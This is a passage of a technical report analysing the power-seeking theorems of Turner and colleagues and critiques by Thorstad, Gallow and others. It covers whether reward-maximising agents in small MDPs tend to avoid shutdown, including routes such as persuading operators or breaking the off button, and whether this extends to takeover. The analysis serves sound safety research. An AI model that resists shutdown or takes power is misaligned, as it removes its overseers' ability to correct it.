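| Rewards to rearrange | Members of the orbit | A room is strictly better | The off state is strictly better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six different numbers | 720 | 540 | 180 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 120 | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 15 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
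| Six equal numbers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The row with 3, 2 and 1 is the orbit that contains both of the functions that differ by a swap. In every row, at least as many functions favor avoiding shutdown as favor shutting down, but the last two rows show why a theorem about every reward function can't promise that a majority of the orbit favors avoidance. An agent that is content everywhere except in one state usually has no reason to resist shutdown, since it can usually get the same reward in the off state as in a room, and an agent that is content everywhere never has a reason. Turner and colleagues claim only "at least as many", and add that the reverse claim fails when the agent has a third place to settle. That requires at least one orbit where more functions favor avoidance than shutdown, which is true here of every row but the last.

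The ratio is 3 to 1 because there are three rooms. Swapping the off state's reward with room A's turns each of the 180 reward functions that favor shutdown into one that makes room A the best. The same works for B and C, and the three sets of results don't overlap, so $3\times180=540$ reward functions favor avoiding shutdown. One such swap is enough to show that at least as many reward functions favor avoiding shutdown as favor shutdown. Turner and colleagues ask whether an environment with a million suitable swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than an environment with one, but leave the question open.

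The ratio also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With the rewards 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the count is still 540 to 180 in favor of avoiding shutdown at a discount rate of $\gamma=0.9$. At $\gamma=\tfrac12$ it is 414 for avoiding shutdown, 234 for allowing it and 72 ties. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the off state with the hub, so the count is 360 to 360.

### Which goals will an agent have?

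Counting the members of an orbit gives each of them the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and add that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. The reason, given in their discussion section, is that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

It is easy to see how much the weights could matter. Suppose designers are $w$ times as likely to end up with any given rearrangement that favors the off state as with any given one that favors a room. The probability that the agent allows shutdown is then

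$$\frac{180w}{180w+540}=\frac{w}{w+3}.$$

With equal weights, the agent allows shutdown with probability $\tfrac14$. The probability rises to $\tfrac12$ at $w=3$ and to 90% at $w=27$. The theorem holds for every $w$.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this his central complaint about the counting. He takes an environment from Turner and colleagues' paper with eight states: a start, the off state, and two rooms, each with an entrance and two inner states. His agent assigns 3 to the off state, 2 to each inner state of the left room, 1 to each inner state of the right room, and 0 to the rest, so it favors shutdown. Swapping the off state's 3 with one of the 1s makes the agent go right, and swapping it with one of the 2s makes it go left. The eight values can be arranged in 1,680 different ways. Under average reward, 1,210 of these make a room strictly better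 than the off state, 321 make the off state strictly best, and 149 are ties.

Thorstad does not dispute that most rearrangements favor avoiding shutdown, but he objects that this fact is "motivationally inert", since an agent acts on the values it has, not on those it would have had after a rearrangement. (He speaks of involutions, which only swap states in pairs, while the definition counts every rearrangement, but the objection works for either.) He argues that the count matters only if it is about nearby possible agents. The argument would then be that an agent with shutdown-seeking values is lucky to have them, because slightly different training could easily have rearranged them.

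He answers with his own values, in which helping an old lady across the street is worth 1 and robbing her is worth −100. A different upbringing might have given him different values, but he doubts that it could easily have swapped these two. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 ways to rearrange the values, and a crime is the best option in 18 of them. This is the same 3 to 1 ratio as in the running example, but it doesn't make a crime any likelier. In the formula, each added crime increases the number of bad rearrangements, but also the weight on the good ones relative to each bad one.

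The example is convincing because so much is already known about how people come to have values. Nothing comparable follows from the definition of an MDP, and Thorstad says that his question is hard to assess in a model that doesn't represent learning or training. His analogy also assumes that the designers' influence favors the good option, since every alternative is a serious harm that any sensible upbringing would discourage. But the alternatives to shutdown may be the jobs that the designers built the agent to do. Someone who wants coffee gives a high reward to the room with the coffee in it, and that choice favors avoiding shutdown. Then $w$ is below 1, and at $w=\tfrac13$ the agent allows shutdown only 10% of the time. So we can't tell whether the count overstates or understates the problem just from knowing that designers don't choose at random.

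### Defaults and burdens

One of the two replies Turner and colleagues offer is that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to reward power-seeking when the theorems' conditions hold. A single goal that favors shutdown, such as saving electricity, doesn't refute this default, because that goal's orbit contains at least as many goals that favor avoiding shutdown as favor it. The result also answers the complaint that the conclusion depends on a conveniently chosen distribution.

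The default does little to answer Thorstad, who argues that we do have information. It also goes beyond the theorem, because moving from "three quarters of the rearrangements" to "a probability of three quarters" means treating rearrangements as equally likely when nothing is known about them. That depends on how someone has divided the world into states. Thorstad uses this dependence in his Dreamland case, which replaces the single off state with many states.

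Their other reply is that even well-intentioned designers may find it hard to specify a member of the orbit that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. This reply does address Thorstad's point that designers use judgment, but he had already responded to it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024). He calls the approach designer-neutral because it assumes almost nothing about the agent's designers, and says we want to know what will happen given the choices they will actually make. At most, he argues, the theorems show that designers should use some judgment. Choosing the right reward function may well be hard, but that claim needs an argument.

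Thorstad is right about the count. In the running example, a designer can easily find one of the 180 favorable rearrangements by giving the off state the largest number. This would be just as easy with three hundred rooms, where the favorable share would be 1 in 301.

There is a better argument for the burden. Under all 180 of those reward functions, the agent lets itself be turned off at the first opportunity and never gets to a room, so it is useless. Under the other 540, it avoids shutdown. None of the 720 produces an agent that goes to a room when nobody objects and allows shutdown when somebody does. The designer can't fix this by penalizing resistance, because giving the hub a reward of −1,000 changes nothing under average reward. This difficulty exists at least for rewards attached to these six states, but it doesn't depend on most rearrangements favoring a room. It would be the same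 if 540 favored shutdown and 180 favored a room.

### What random goals predict

Gallow keeps the assumption that goals are random. He considers it a fair concern that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, but sets this aside. His agent, Sia, assigns a utility to each way the world might turn out. We expect the same utility for every outcome, our uncertainty about each is symmetric around that expectation, and learning one utility tells us nothing about the others. This amounts to using a single family of distributions, an approach Turner and colleagues avoided, though their IID case with a symmetric source falls within the family.

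His basic result is that an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. Suppose a lottery picked the room in the running example instead of the agent. The agent would then compare the off state with an average of the three rooms, and it would prefer each option half the time. The whole advantage of avoiding shutdown comes from the agent's ability to choose later.

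When Sia can choose again later, Gallow finds a bias toward acts that lead to more choices. He illustrates it with a game in which she is offered a different prize every day and the game ends when she takes one. Taking today's prize is only one of her possible plans, and many others begin with waiting, so she will very probably wait. The running example has the same structure, with one plan that allows shutdown and three that avoid it. If the desires for the four outcomes have the same normal distribution, each plan is best with probability $\tfrac14$, so the odds are again 3 to 1 in favor of avoiding shutdown. Without the assumption of a common normal distribution, Gallow can still guarantee that each of four acts has at least a 1 in 8 chance of being best.

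The result holds for two kinds of planner. A resolute agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and most plans involve waiting. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want later and plans accordingly, so it compares today's prize with the best of the others.

Gallow therefore agrees with Turner and colleagues about the running example but disagrees about how much follows from it, because having more choices isn't the same as staying alive. In one of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her plans begin with playing, so a resolute Sia with random desires will probably play. A preference for keeping options open leads an agent to avoid shutdown when shutdown is the branch with fewer options, as it is in the six-state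 example. Neither the default nor the burden on designers can establish that real decisions have this structure, since both replies concern the agent's goals rather than its situation.

Gallow also distinguishes being more likely than an alternative from being likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to say 500,000,000. In the running example, avoiding shutdown is likely, at three to one, but any particular room is no more likely than the off state. The count is therefore evidence about whether the agent will resist being turned off but not about what it will do afterwards, which matters if the worry is that it will go on to harm people.

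Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses an abstract decision-theoretic model to assess the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. He concludes that the claim contains at least some truth but may have limited value for prediction, because without information about an agent's final goals, its options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

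## The proof that most reward functions avoid shutdown

Counting the members of an orbit is enough for the six-state example but not for every environment, so Turner and colleagues use a general argument about where agents end up. Their Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run outcomes. Corollary 6.14 follows from it and compares a 1-cycle with everything else the agent could settle into. When that 1-cycle is the off state, the corollary implies that agents maximizing average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

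### The theorem and its corollary

Let $K$ and $L$ be two sets of RSDs (long-run shares of time spent in each state) available from a state $s$. For a distribution $\mathcal D$ over reward functions, write $\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(L)$ for the probability that some policy with an RSD in $L$ maximizes average reward. If an RSD in $K$ ties with one in $L$ for best, both sets count as optimal.

The theorem has two conditions:

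- $L$ contains a copy of $K$. Some relabelling that swaps states in pairs turns every RSD in $K$ into an RSD in $L$.
- Non-dominated RSDs outside $K$ and $L$ have no states in common with the RSDs inside them.

Under these conditions,

$$\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(L)\ \ge_{\text{most}}\ \mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(K).$$

If $L$ also contains a non-dominated RSD that is not part of the copy, the reverse statement fails.

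In the running example, take $K=\{\mathbf e_\varnothing\}$ and $L=\{\mathbf e_A,\mathbf e_B,\mathbf e_C\}$. Swapping $\varnothing$ and A turns the only RSD in $K$ into one in $L$, and there are no RSDs outside the two sets. The theorem also covers larger sets, as in Turner and colleagues' example of a robot that can walk through three similar rooms. If the robot can stand still anywhere, its non-dominated RSDs are single positions, with equally many in each room. The theorem then implies that the robot tends to end up in one of two given rooms rather than in the third.

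An example that is not in the paper shows why the condition on shared states matters. An agent in a room can idle there forever, switch itself off permanently, or pace back and forth between the room and a corridor where it can't stop. Its RSDs are $\mathbf e_{\text{room}}$, $\mathbf e_\varnothing$ and $\tfrac12(\mathbf e_{\text{room}}+\mathbf e_{\text{corridor}})$. The rewards 3, 2 and 0 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Being off is best in three of them, idling in two and pacing in one.

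Being off is therefore optimal for three of the reward functions and idling for two, even though swapping the room and the off state turns one RSD exactly into the other. The counts differ because pacing also uses the room. When the corridor has reward 3, the off state 2 and the room 0, the agent prefers to be off. If the off state and the room trade rewards, the agent prefers pacing, which earns 2.5 per step, to idling, which earns 2, so idling doesn't gain the case that being off loses.

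Corollary 6.14 avoids this difficulty by putting everything except one 1-cycle on the same side. Suppose that from $s$ the agent can be sure of reaching a 1-cycle $x$ and staying there, and can do the same with a different 1-cycle $y$. Then

$$\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}\big(\text{RSD}(s)\setminus\{\mathbf e_x\}\big)\ \ge_{\text{most}}\ \mathbb P_{\mathcal D}\big(\{\mathbf e_x\}\big),$$

and if there is a third such 1-cycle, the reverse fails. In the corridor example, with $x$ as the off state, the comparison is now 3 to 3, because the order that favors pacing counts against shutdown.

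### Exchanging two rewards

The corollary has a short proof for individual reward functions. Let $y$ be any 1-cycle other than $\varnothing$ that the agent can be sure of reaching, such as room A. Suppose that under $R$ the agent does strictly better by ending in the off state than by ending in any other way. Then in particular $R(\varnothing)>R(y)$. Let $\phi$ exchange the rewards of these two states and leave all the others alone:

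$$(\phi\cdot R)(y)=R(\varnothing)\ >\ R(y)=(\phi\cdot R)(\varnothing).$$

Under the new reward function, staying in $y$ earns more per step than being off, so ending in the off state is no longer optimal. Swapping the same two rewards again restores $R$, so the swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Each reward function in the orbit that makes shutdown optimal therefore has its own partner that doesn't, so shutdown can't be optimal for a majority of the orbit.

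The proof only requires $y$ to be better than the off state after the swap, not to be the best place to end up. So one other 1-cycle is enough in an environment of any size, whatever loops and lotteries the rest of it contains.

The argument extends to distributions. Let $p_{\mathcal D}$ be the probability that ending in the off state is strictly best, and $q_{\mathcal D}$ the probability that it is not among the best. The off state is optimal with probability $1-q_{\mathcal D}$ and some other RSD is optimal with probability $1-p_{\mathcal D}$, so $\mathcal D$ favors shutdown exactly when $p_{\mathcal D}>q_{\mathcal D}$. Because the swap turns reward functions that strictly favor the off state into ones that reject it, a distribution that favors shutdown satisfies

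$$p_{\phi\cdot\mathcal D}\ \le\ q_{\mathcal D}\ <\ p_{\mathcal D}\ \le\ q_{\phi\cdot\mathcal D},$$

and its partner $\phi\cdot\mathcal D$ favors avoiding shutdown.

Turner and colleagues get the corollary by taking $K=\{\mathbf e_\varnothing\}$ and letting $L$ contain every other RSD. Every RSD is then in $K$ or $L$, so the condition on shared states holds automatically. Most of the work in their proof of the theorem is handling the case where some RSDs are in neither set. They restrict the relabelling to move only states that appear in $K$ or $L$, then use the condition on shared states to show that it leaves the remaining RSDs unchanged.

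If the only RSDs are two 1-cycles, the swap works in both directions, so every orbit splits evenly. With a third 1-cycle $z$, not every orbit does. One example is the orbit of the reward function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to all the others. Ending in the off state is strictly best for only one member, the one that rewards the off state. Ending elsewhere is strictly best for at least two, the ones that reward $y$ and $z$. Avoiding shutdown is strictly best for more members of this orbit, so the claim that shutdown does at least as well in every orbit is false.

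A third 1-cycle is sufficient for this but not necessary. The corridor example has only two. Of the three reward functions in this orbit, one rewards being off and favors shutdown, one rewards being in the room and favors idling, and one rewards being in the corridor and favors pacing. The majority against shutdown is therefore 2 to 1. The theorem covers this case because pacing is a non-dominated RSD outside the copy.

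### Ending in a state and entering it

The corollary is weak for an ordinary 1-cycle, because the agent may still pass through it on the way elsewhere. But an agent that enters the off state stays there, since $\text{RSD}(\varnothing)=\{\mathbf e_\varnothing\}$. So if all transitions are deterministic and the agent's best outcome lies elsewhere, it must never enter the off state.

Thorstad describes 1-cycles as "states which can only transition into themselves" and says that agents tend to avoid them. His description fits only absorbing states, since an agent can leave other 1-cycles. Agents also don't tend to avoid absorbing states in general, since every room in the running example is one.

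In environments with chance, the corollary shows only that agents tend not to choose certain shutdown, not that they tend never to enter the off state. It compares $\mathbf e_\varnothing$ with every other RSD, including those that put most of their weight on the off state. Suppose the only way into room C is a door that switches the agent off nine times out of ten. Going through the door gives the RSD $0.9\,\mathbf e_\varnothing+0.1\,\mathbf e_C$. An agent with reward 1 in room C and 0 everywhere else will go through it, and that agent counts as one that ends up somewhere other than the off state under the corollary. Gallow's Russian roulette player accepts the same kind of gamble.

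### Dying in Pac-Man

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to Pac-Man. They keep the game's rules for how things move but remove its score, so any state can have any reward, and most of the resulting reward functions look nothing like the score. In their example, a ghost is just to the left of the player. If the player goes left, it dies at once and enters a terminal "game over" state that shows the final board. The other directions leave thousands of RSDs within reach, none of which is available after going left. The corollary therefore implies that average-optimal agents tend not to go left.

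The Pac-Man example is persuasive, but it shows only that agents tend not to die immediately to the ghost on the left. It doesn't settle whether they tend to stay alive. Each final configuration is a separate state, so the 1-cycles an agent can reach by avoiding that ghost include the game-over screens for other ways of dying. An agent whose favorite state is a screen showing Pac-Man dead in the far corner therefore counts as avoiding the ghost.

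The example also requires predictable ghosts, because the corollary applies only if the agent can be sure of reaching a second 1-cycle. If a ghost moved at random, the player generally couldn't be certain which configuration the game would end in, so the alternatives to immediate death would be mixtures of many final screens. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that irregular randomness can make the conditions of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy.

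Randomness can reverse the result, for example if a lottery chooses among the running example's three rooms once the agent reaches the hub. The off state is then the only 1-cycle the agent can be sure of reaching. There are six ways to give one state reward 0 and the other five reward 1. If the off state has the 0, the agent avoids shutdown. If a room has it, the lottery is worth $\tfrac23$ on average and being off is worth 1, so the agent allows shutdown. If the start or the hub has it, the two options tie. Shutdown is therefore better in three cases and worse in one. With one reward of 1 and five of 0, these counts are reversed, so neither option does at least as well as the other in every orbit.

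### Small steps toward shutdown

The corollary is about where an agent ends up, and Turner and colleagues warn that the theorem behind it doesn't determine which actions the agent takes to get there. An agent can move toward the off state without ending up in it. For example, an environment could have five states in a row, the last of which is the off state. In each of the first four, the agent can stay where it is or move one step closer to the off state, and it can never go back.

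Assign five different rewards to these states in all 120 possible ways. Each state has the highest reward in 24 of them, so an agent starting in state 1 ends up in the off state in one fifth of cases. The corollary holds here by 96 to 24. But an observer who watched the agent's individual decisions would see something else:

| Where the agent is | Staying there forever is best | Moving on is best |
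|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 24 | 96 |
| State 2 | 30 | 90 |
| State 3 | 40 | 80 |
| State 4 | 60 | 60 |

Reward functions have no tendency to avoid shutdown at any single decision. In the first three states, most of them favor moving closer to shutdown, because doing so keeps the other states on the way within reach. In state 4, only one alternative to the off state is left, so reward functions split evenly. The overall share that reaches shutdown, one fifth, is the product of the shares that move on at each step, $\tfrac45\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12$.

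The running example has no such gap, because at its start the off state is on one branch and the three rooms are on the other. A real attempt to switch off an AI system resembles the running example if it comes while the agent still has many options, and state 4 if it comes after the agent has given up all but one. In the second case, the count gives no reason to expect the agent to resist.

In the opposite extreme case, every policy eventually leads to the off state. Then $\text{RSD}(s)=\{\mathbf e_\varnothing\}$, there is no second 1-cycle and the corollary doesn't apply. All policies earn the same average reward, $R(\varnothing)$, so an agent maximizing average reward has no reason to delay its shutdown. This is the case for a machine that must eventually wear out, if the model includes the wearing out.

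An agent could still prefer to delay shutdown if rewards along the way break ties, as they do when one takes the limit of optimality as the discount rate approaches 1. Suppose each room in the running example leads to the off state after one step. The agent then compares two steps of being off with one step in the hub and one in the best room. It delays shutdown if

$$R(\varnothing)\ <\ \tfrac12\big(R(\text{hub})+\max(R(\text{A}),R(\text{B}),R(\text{C}))\big).$$

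With independent uniform rewards, the right-hand side averages $\tfrac12(\tfrac12+\tfrac34)=\tfrac58$, which is also the probability that the agent delays shutdown. The agent still tends to delay shutdown, but the probability is lower than the $\tfrac34$ for rooms that last forever, and Corollary 6.14 doesn't account for this tendency.

### Ways of staying on

In the running example, avoiding shutdown is a single arrow from the start to the hub. The arrow could represent disabling the button, hiding, or persuading the operators to wait. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if physically possible, but the corollary doesn't determine how they would do it.

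For example, suppose two routes to the hub replace the arrow. On one, the agent talks the operators out of the shutdown, and on the other, it breaks the button. If both are certain to work, the RSDs available from the start don't change. Three quarters of the rearrangements of eight different rewards favor a room, and for each of those, the two routes earn the same average reward.

The tie disappears if one route is less reliable. Suppose talking works nine times in ten, and the operators switch the agent off when it fails. Talking then earns 90% of the best room's reward plus 10% of the off state's reward, so every agent that strictly prefers a room to the off state will break the button. The same happens if talking works 999 times in 1,000. As with the hub, a penalty on the state in which the agent breaks the button makes no difference. This preference for the most reliable method comes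 from maximizing average reward in a world where breaking the button works slightly more often than talking, not from how many reward functions favor a room.

The calculation assumes that breaking the button leaves no lasting trace. But a room with angry operators and a broken button could be a different state from the same room with a working button. The agent could then receive different rewards in the two states for as long as it stayed in the room.

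### From staying on to taking power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad grants the inference from the corollary to shutdown avoidance but objects to "premise shifting" in the argument that AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe. That argument requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks the theorems most naturally support Shutdown Avoidance, the claim that an agent already pursuing such goals would probably resist being turned off. This counters the suggestion that we could simply switch such an agent off, but it doesn't show that agents would have such goals.

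The introduction to Turner's dissertation uses the result to answer a common reaction to the problem of aligning AI with human purposes, which is that if an AI does something bad, we should just turn it off. Turner replies that the vast majority of objective functions give a higher score to plans that avoid shutdown, and that an AI smarter than any human would have prepared for an attempt to turn it off. But he also predicts there that most possible objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, which is much closer to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

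Turner and colleagues take a similar step as a conjecture, extrapolating that when the discount rate is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents in the environment. They admit that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

Thorstad considers two arguments that might fill the gap. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can, so that nobody can remove those options. Citing Gallow, he replies that disempowering humans could itself remove options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with. Even an agent that values its options may not value them enough to cause a catastrophe to keep them. The second argument is that the theorems already show agents seeking power. But POWER is an agent's ability to achieve its goals,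 whatever they are, and an agent could increase it to benefit humanity or save the whales.

The objection succeeds. The running example contains no people, and the count would be the same if all three rooms were harmless. Corollary 6.14 has no bearing on human disempowerment without substantial further premises.

The corollary isn't needed for Shutdown Avoidance as Thorstad formulates it. An agent that already intends to take control usually can't do so once it is off, which is Russell's coffee argument with a different goal. The corollary is useful for a broader group of agents, whose goals are unspecified and may be mundane. For them, it supports the worry that people couldn't easily correct a mistake by switching the agent off, which is a real concern but much less serious than a takeover.

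### Agents that discount the future

Corollary 6.14 assumes that the agent maximizes average reward. With a discount rate below 1, the step spent in the hub counts. Dividing the two discounted values in the running example by $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$, after removing the reward at the start, leaves a simple comparison. The agent allows shutdown when

$$R(\varnothing)\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,R(\text{hub})+\gamma\,\max\big(R(\text{A}),R(\text{B}),R(\text{C})\big).$$

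If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is a number between 0 and 1 with an average of $\tfrac12(1-\gamma)+\tfrac34\gamma$. The probability that the off state's reward exceeds it is 1 minus this average, so

$$\mathbb P(\text{allowing shutdown is optimal})=\frac12-\frac{\gamma}{4}.$$

The paper doesn't contain this formula or the counts that follow, which are calculated here from its definitions. The probability that the agent allows shutdown is $\tfrac12$ if it cares only about the next step, 0.375 at $\gamma=\tfrac12$, 0.275 at $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tfrac14$ at $\gamma=1$. With uniform rewards, an agent with any discount rate above 0 is therefore more likely to avoid shutdown than to allow it.

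Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.9 compares two actions at a state $s$, using the visit distributions of the policies that take each one. Suppose that the distributions for action $a$ contain an exact copy of those for action $a'$, and that the agent can reach the states on each branch from $s$ only by taking that branch's action. Then for most reward functions, $a$ is at least as likely to be optimal as $a'$, for every discount rate $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. In their example, a robot crosses a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase immediately strictly reduces what the robot can do later, so the proposition suggests that optimal policies tend not to do it.

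The running example does not meet the condition. Allowing shutdown gives the visit distribution $\mathbf e_{\text{start}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\mathbf e_\varnothing$, in which all later visits are to a single state. Avoiding it gives $\mathbf e_{\text{start}}+\gamma\mathbf e_{\text{hub}}+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\mathbf e_X$, in which later visits are split between the hub and a room $X$. Relabelling states cannot turn the first distribution into the second, because it cannot split one state's visits between two states. If the agent could stay in the hub forever, the copy would exist, because swapping $\varnothing$ and the hub would turn "off forever" into "in the hub forever".

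A version with only four states (the start, the off state, the hub and room A) shows that the missing copy matters. If three states have reward 1 and the fourth has reward 0, the orbit has four members. The table compares the two sides of the inequality for each.

| State with reward 0 | Allowing shutdown | Avoiding shutdown | Better choice for $0<\gamma<1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | Tie |
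| Off state | 0 | 1 | Avoid |
| Hub | 1 | $\gamma$ | Allow |
| Room A | 1 | $1-\gamma$ | Allow |

Shutdown wins by 2 to 1 with one tie at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. The agent must pass through the hub to reach room A, so a low reward in either the hub or room A counts against going there, while only a low reward in the off state counts against shutting down. At $\gamma=1$ the hub's reward no longer matters, so its row becomes a tie and the result is 1 to 1, as the corollary requires. If the agent could stay in the hub, the row for room A would become a tie, and the result would be 1 to 1 at every discount rate between 0 and 1.

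Adding rooms doesn't remove the problem. In the six-state example with $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the rewards 0, 0, 0, −1, −3 and −9 can be arranged in 120 different ways, of which 54 favor allowing shutdown, 48 favor avoiding it and 18 are ties. Exchanging the rewards of the hub and the off state pairs each of the 48 with one of the 54. In the six left over, all three rooms have a negative reward and the other states have 0, so the agent prefers to be off. The counts are the same at any other discount rate strictly between 0 and 1 if each penalty is more than $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ times the size of the previous one. Under average reward, however, 60 arrangements of the original six rewards favor avoiding shutdown, 6 favor allowing it and 54 are ties.

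So the running example does not satisfy the definition of "most" at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, because the definition requires the comparison to hold in every orbit. The uniform distribution still favors avoiding shutdown, and so do many other orbits.

Thorstad claims that in the paper's eight-state environment with a left and a right room, for any discount rate and most reward functions, going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left, and going left is at least as likely to be optimal as shutting down. Proposition 6.9 does establish the first comparison, but the second fails because the agent reaches the left room through an entrance where it can't stay.

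One way to check this is to give seven of the eight states reward 1 and the other reward 0. At every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal and going left is not if the 0 is at the left room's entrance or at the only state in that room where the agent can stay. Going left is optimal and shutdown is not if the 0 is at the off state. The other five cases are ties, so shutdown is better in two cases and going left is better in one.

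Thorstad's ranking is correct under average reward. Theorem 6.13 proves it, because the left room's RSDs contain a copy of $\mathbf e_\varnothing$ and the right room's RSDs share no states with the left room's RSDs or with $\mathbf e_\varnothing$. His objections don't depend on the mistake, since in making it he credits the theorems with more than they establish. Turner and colleagues restrict their conclusion about shutdown to agents that maximize average reward.

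A sufficiently high discount rate brings any particular reward function into line with its average-reward verdict, as long as that verdict isn't a tie. In the running example, let $M$ be the highest reward among the rooms, and suppose that $R(\text{hub})<R(\varnothing)<M$. The agent avoids shutdown when

$$\gamma\ >\ \frac{R(\varnothing)-R(\text{hub})}{M-R(\text{hub})}.$$

For the reward function that gives 2 to the off state, 3 to room B and 0 to the hub, this gives the threshold of $\tfrac23$ found earlier. But no threshold below 1 works for all reward functions. POWER is continuous at $\gamma=1$, so a strict difference in POWER at $\gamma=1$ persists at discount rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work. Turner's dissertation lists ways to transfer incentives across discount rates among its results, but no such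 result can make avoiding shutdown win in every orbit of the running example when $\gamma$ is below 1.

With discounting, designers can also get an agent to allow shutdown by penalizing the hub. If the hub's reward is −1,000 and the other rewards are unchanged, the threshold rises from $\tfrac23$ to $\tfrac{1002}{1003}$, or about 0.999. An agent with $\gamma=0.99$ then allows shutdown, whereas an agent maximizing average reward would still go to room B.

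## How the result changes when shutdown is modelled differently

Corollary 6.14 covers shutdown because Turner and colleagues represent being off as a single state, let its reward vary like any other, and give the agent no way out of it. Tarsney objects that power-seeking theorems make substantial assumptions about the decisions an agent faces and suppose that its goal is made up of separate rewards for each step. The running example shows how much each assumption about shutdown matters. In the baseline, the agent maximizes average reward, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and shutdown is best with probability $\tfrac14$. The probabilities and counts for the variants below are original to this report.

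### The reward for being off

Reinforcement learning usually divides training into episodes, such as single games of Pac-Man, and an agent gets no reward after an episode ends. In an MDP, the end of an episode is therefore an absorbing state whose reward is always 0. If shutdown ends the episode, the off state's reward is fixed at 0 instead of random, and whether optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown depends on the range of the other rewards.

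| Other states' rewards are uniform between | Shutdown is best if the off state's reward comes from the same range | Shutdown is best if the off state's reward is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | $\tfrac14$ | 0 |
| −1 and 0 | $\tfrac14$ | 1 |
| −1 and 1 | $\tfrac14$ | $\tfrac18$ |

The $\tfrac18$ is the probability that all three rooms have negative rewards, $(\tfrac12)^3$. If each room's reward is negative with probability $q$, shutdown is best with probability $q^3$, which returns to $\tfrac14$ when $q$ is about 0.63. Adding rooms also lowers this probability faster than it does when the off state has a random reward too. With ten rooms and rewards between −1 and 1, the probability is $\tfrac1{1024}$ instead of $\tfrac1{11}$.

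Adding a constant $c$ to every state's reward normally changes nothing, because the average reward of every policy rises by $c$. If the off state stays at 0, only an agent that stays on collects the constant. Under discounting, an agent that runs for $N$ steps before the episode ends collects an extra

$$c\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{N-1})=c\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma},$$

which grows with $N$ if $c$ is positive. With $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the extra reward is 1 for one step, about 6.5 for ten steps and 10 for an agent that never stops.

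The coffee robot, with reward 1 in room A and 0 everywhere else, avoids shutdown. If 2 is subtracted from the reward of every state except the off state, room A has reward −1, the other rooms have −2, and the off state still has 0. The robot prefers room A to the other rooms by the same margin as before, but it now prefers being off to being in any room. Designers sometimes give an agent a small penalty for every step to make it finish faster, and if shutdown stops the penalties, the agent may prefer shutdown.

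Corollary 6.14 is still true when the off state's reward is fixed at 0, but it covers many reward functions that this convention rules out. Its proof exchanges rewards between states, which generally gives the off state a nonzero reward. Of the 720 ways to assign the rewards 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, 120 give the 0 to the off state, and all 120 favor avoiding shutdown. With the rewards 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5, all 120 favor allowing it. In both cases, 540 of the full 720 assignments favor avoiding shutdown and 180 favor allowing it.

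*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) uses the same kind of exchange. It swaps the reward of the shutdown state with the reward of each of $n$ states that the agent could otherwise keep returning to, and concludes that a share $\frac{n}{n+1}$ of the goals it considers favor avoiding shutdown. In the running example $n$ is 3, which again gives $\tfrac34$. This argument also works only if the goals can give the shutdown state a reward other than 0.

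Neither convention is right for every agent. A value of 0 for shutdown fits a game that stops when the agent dies, because the agent receives no further reward. But if an agent's goal is about the world rather than its own rewards, being off isn't automatically worth 0. For example, a robot that wants coffee made loses less by being shut down if someone else will then make the coffee.

### A world that goes on without the agent

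Suppose the three rooms are in a building that is warm by day and cold by night. An agent that is on can keep its room at a steady temperature, but once it is off, the room alternates between warm and cold. The off state therefore becomes two states, $\varnothing_1$ and $\varnothing_2$, which lead to each other. After shutdown, the agent spends half its time in each, so its long-run state distribution is $\tfrac12(\mathbf e_{\varnothing_1}+\mathbf e_{\varnothing_2})$ and its average reward is the mean of two uniform draws.

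If that mean is $Y$, each room has a lower reward with probability $Y$, so all three do with probability $Y^3$. Shutdown is therefore best with probability

$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac{U_1+U_2}{2}\Big)^3\Big]=\frac18\Big(2\cdot\frac14+6\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac12\Big)=\frac3{16},$$

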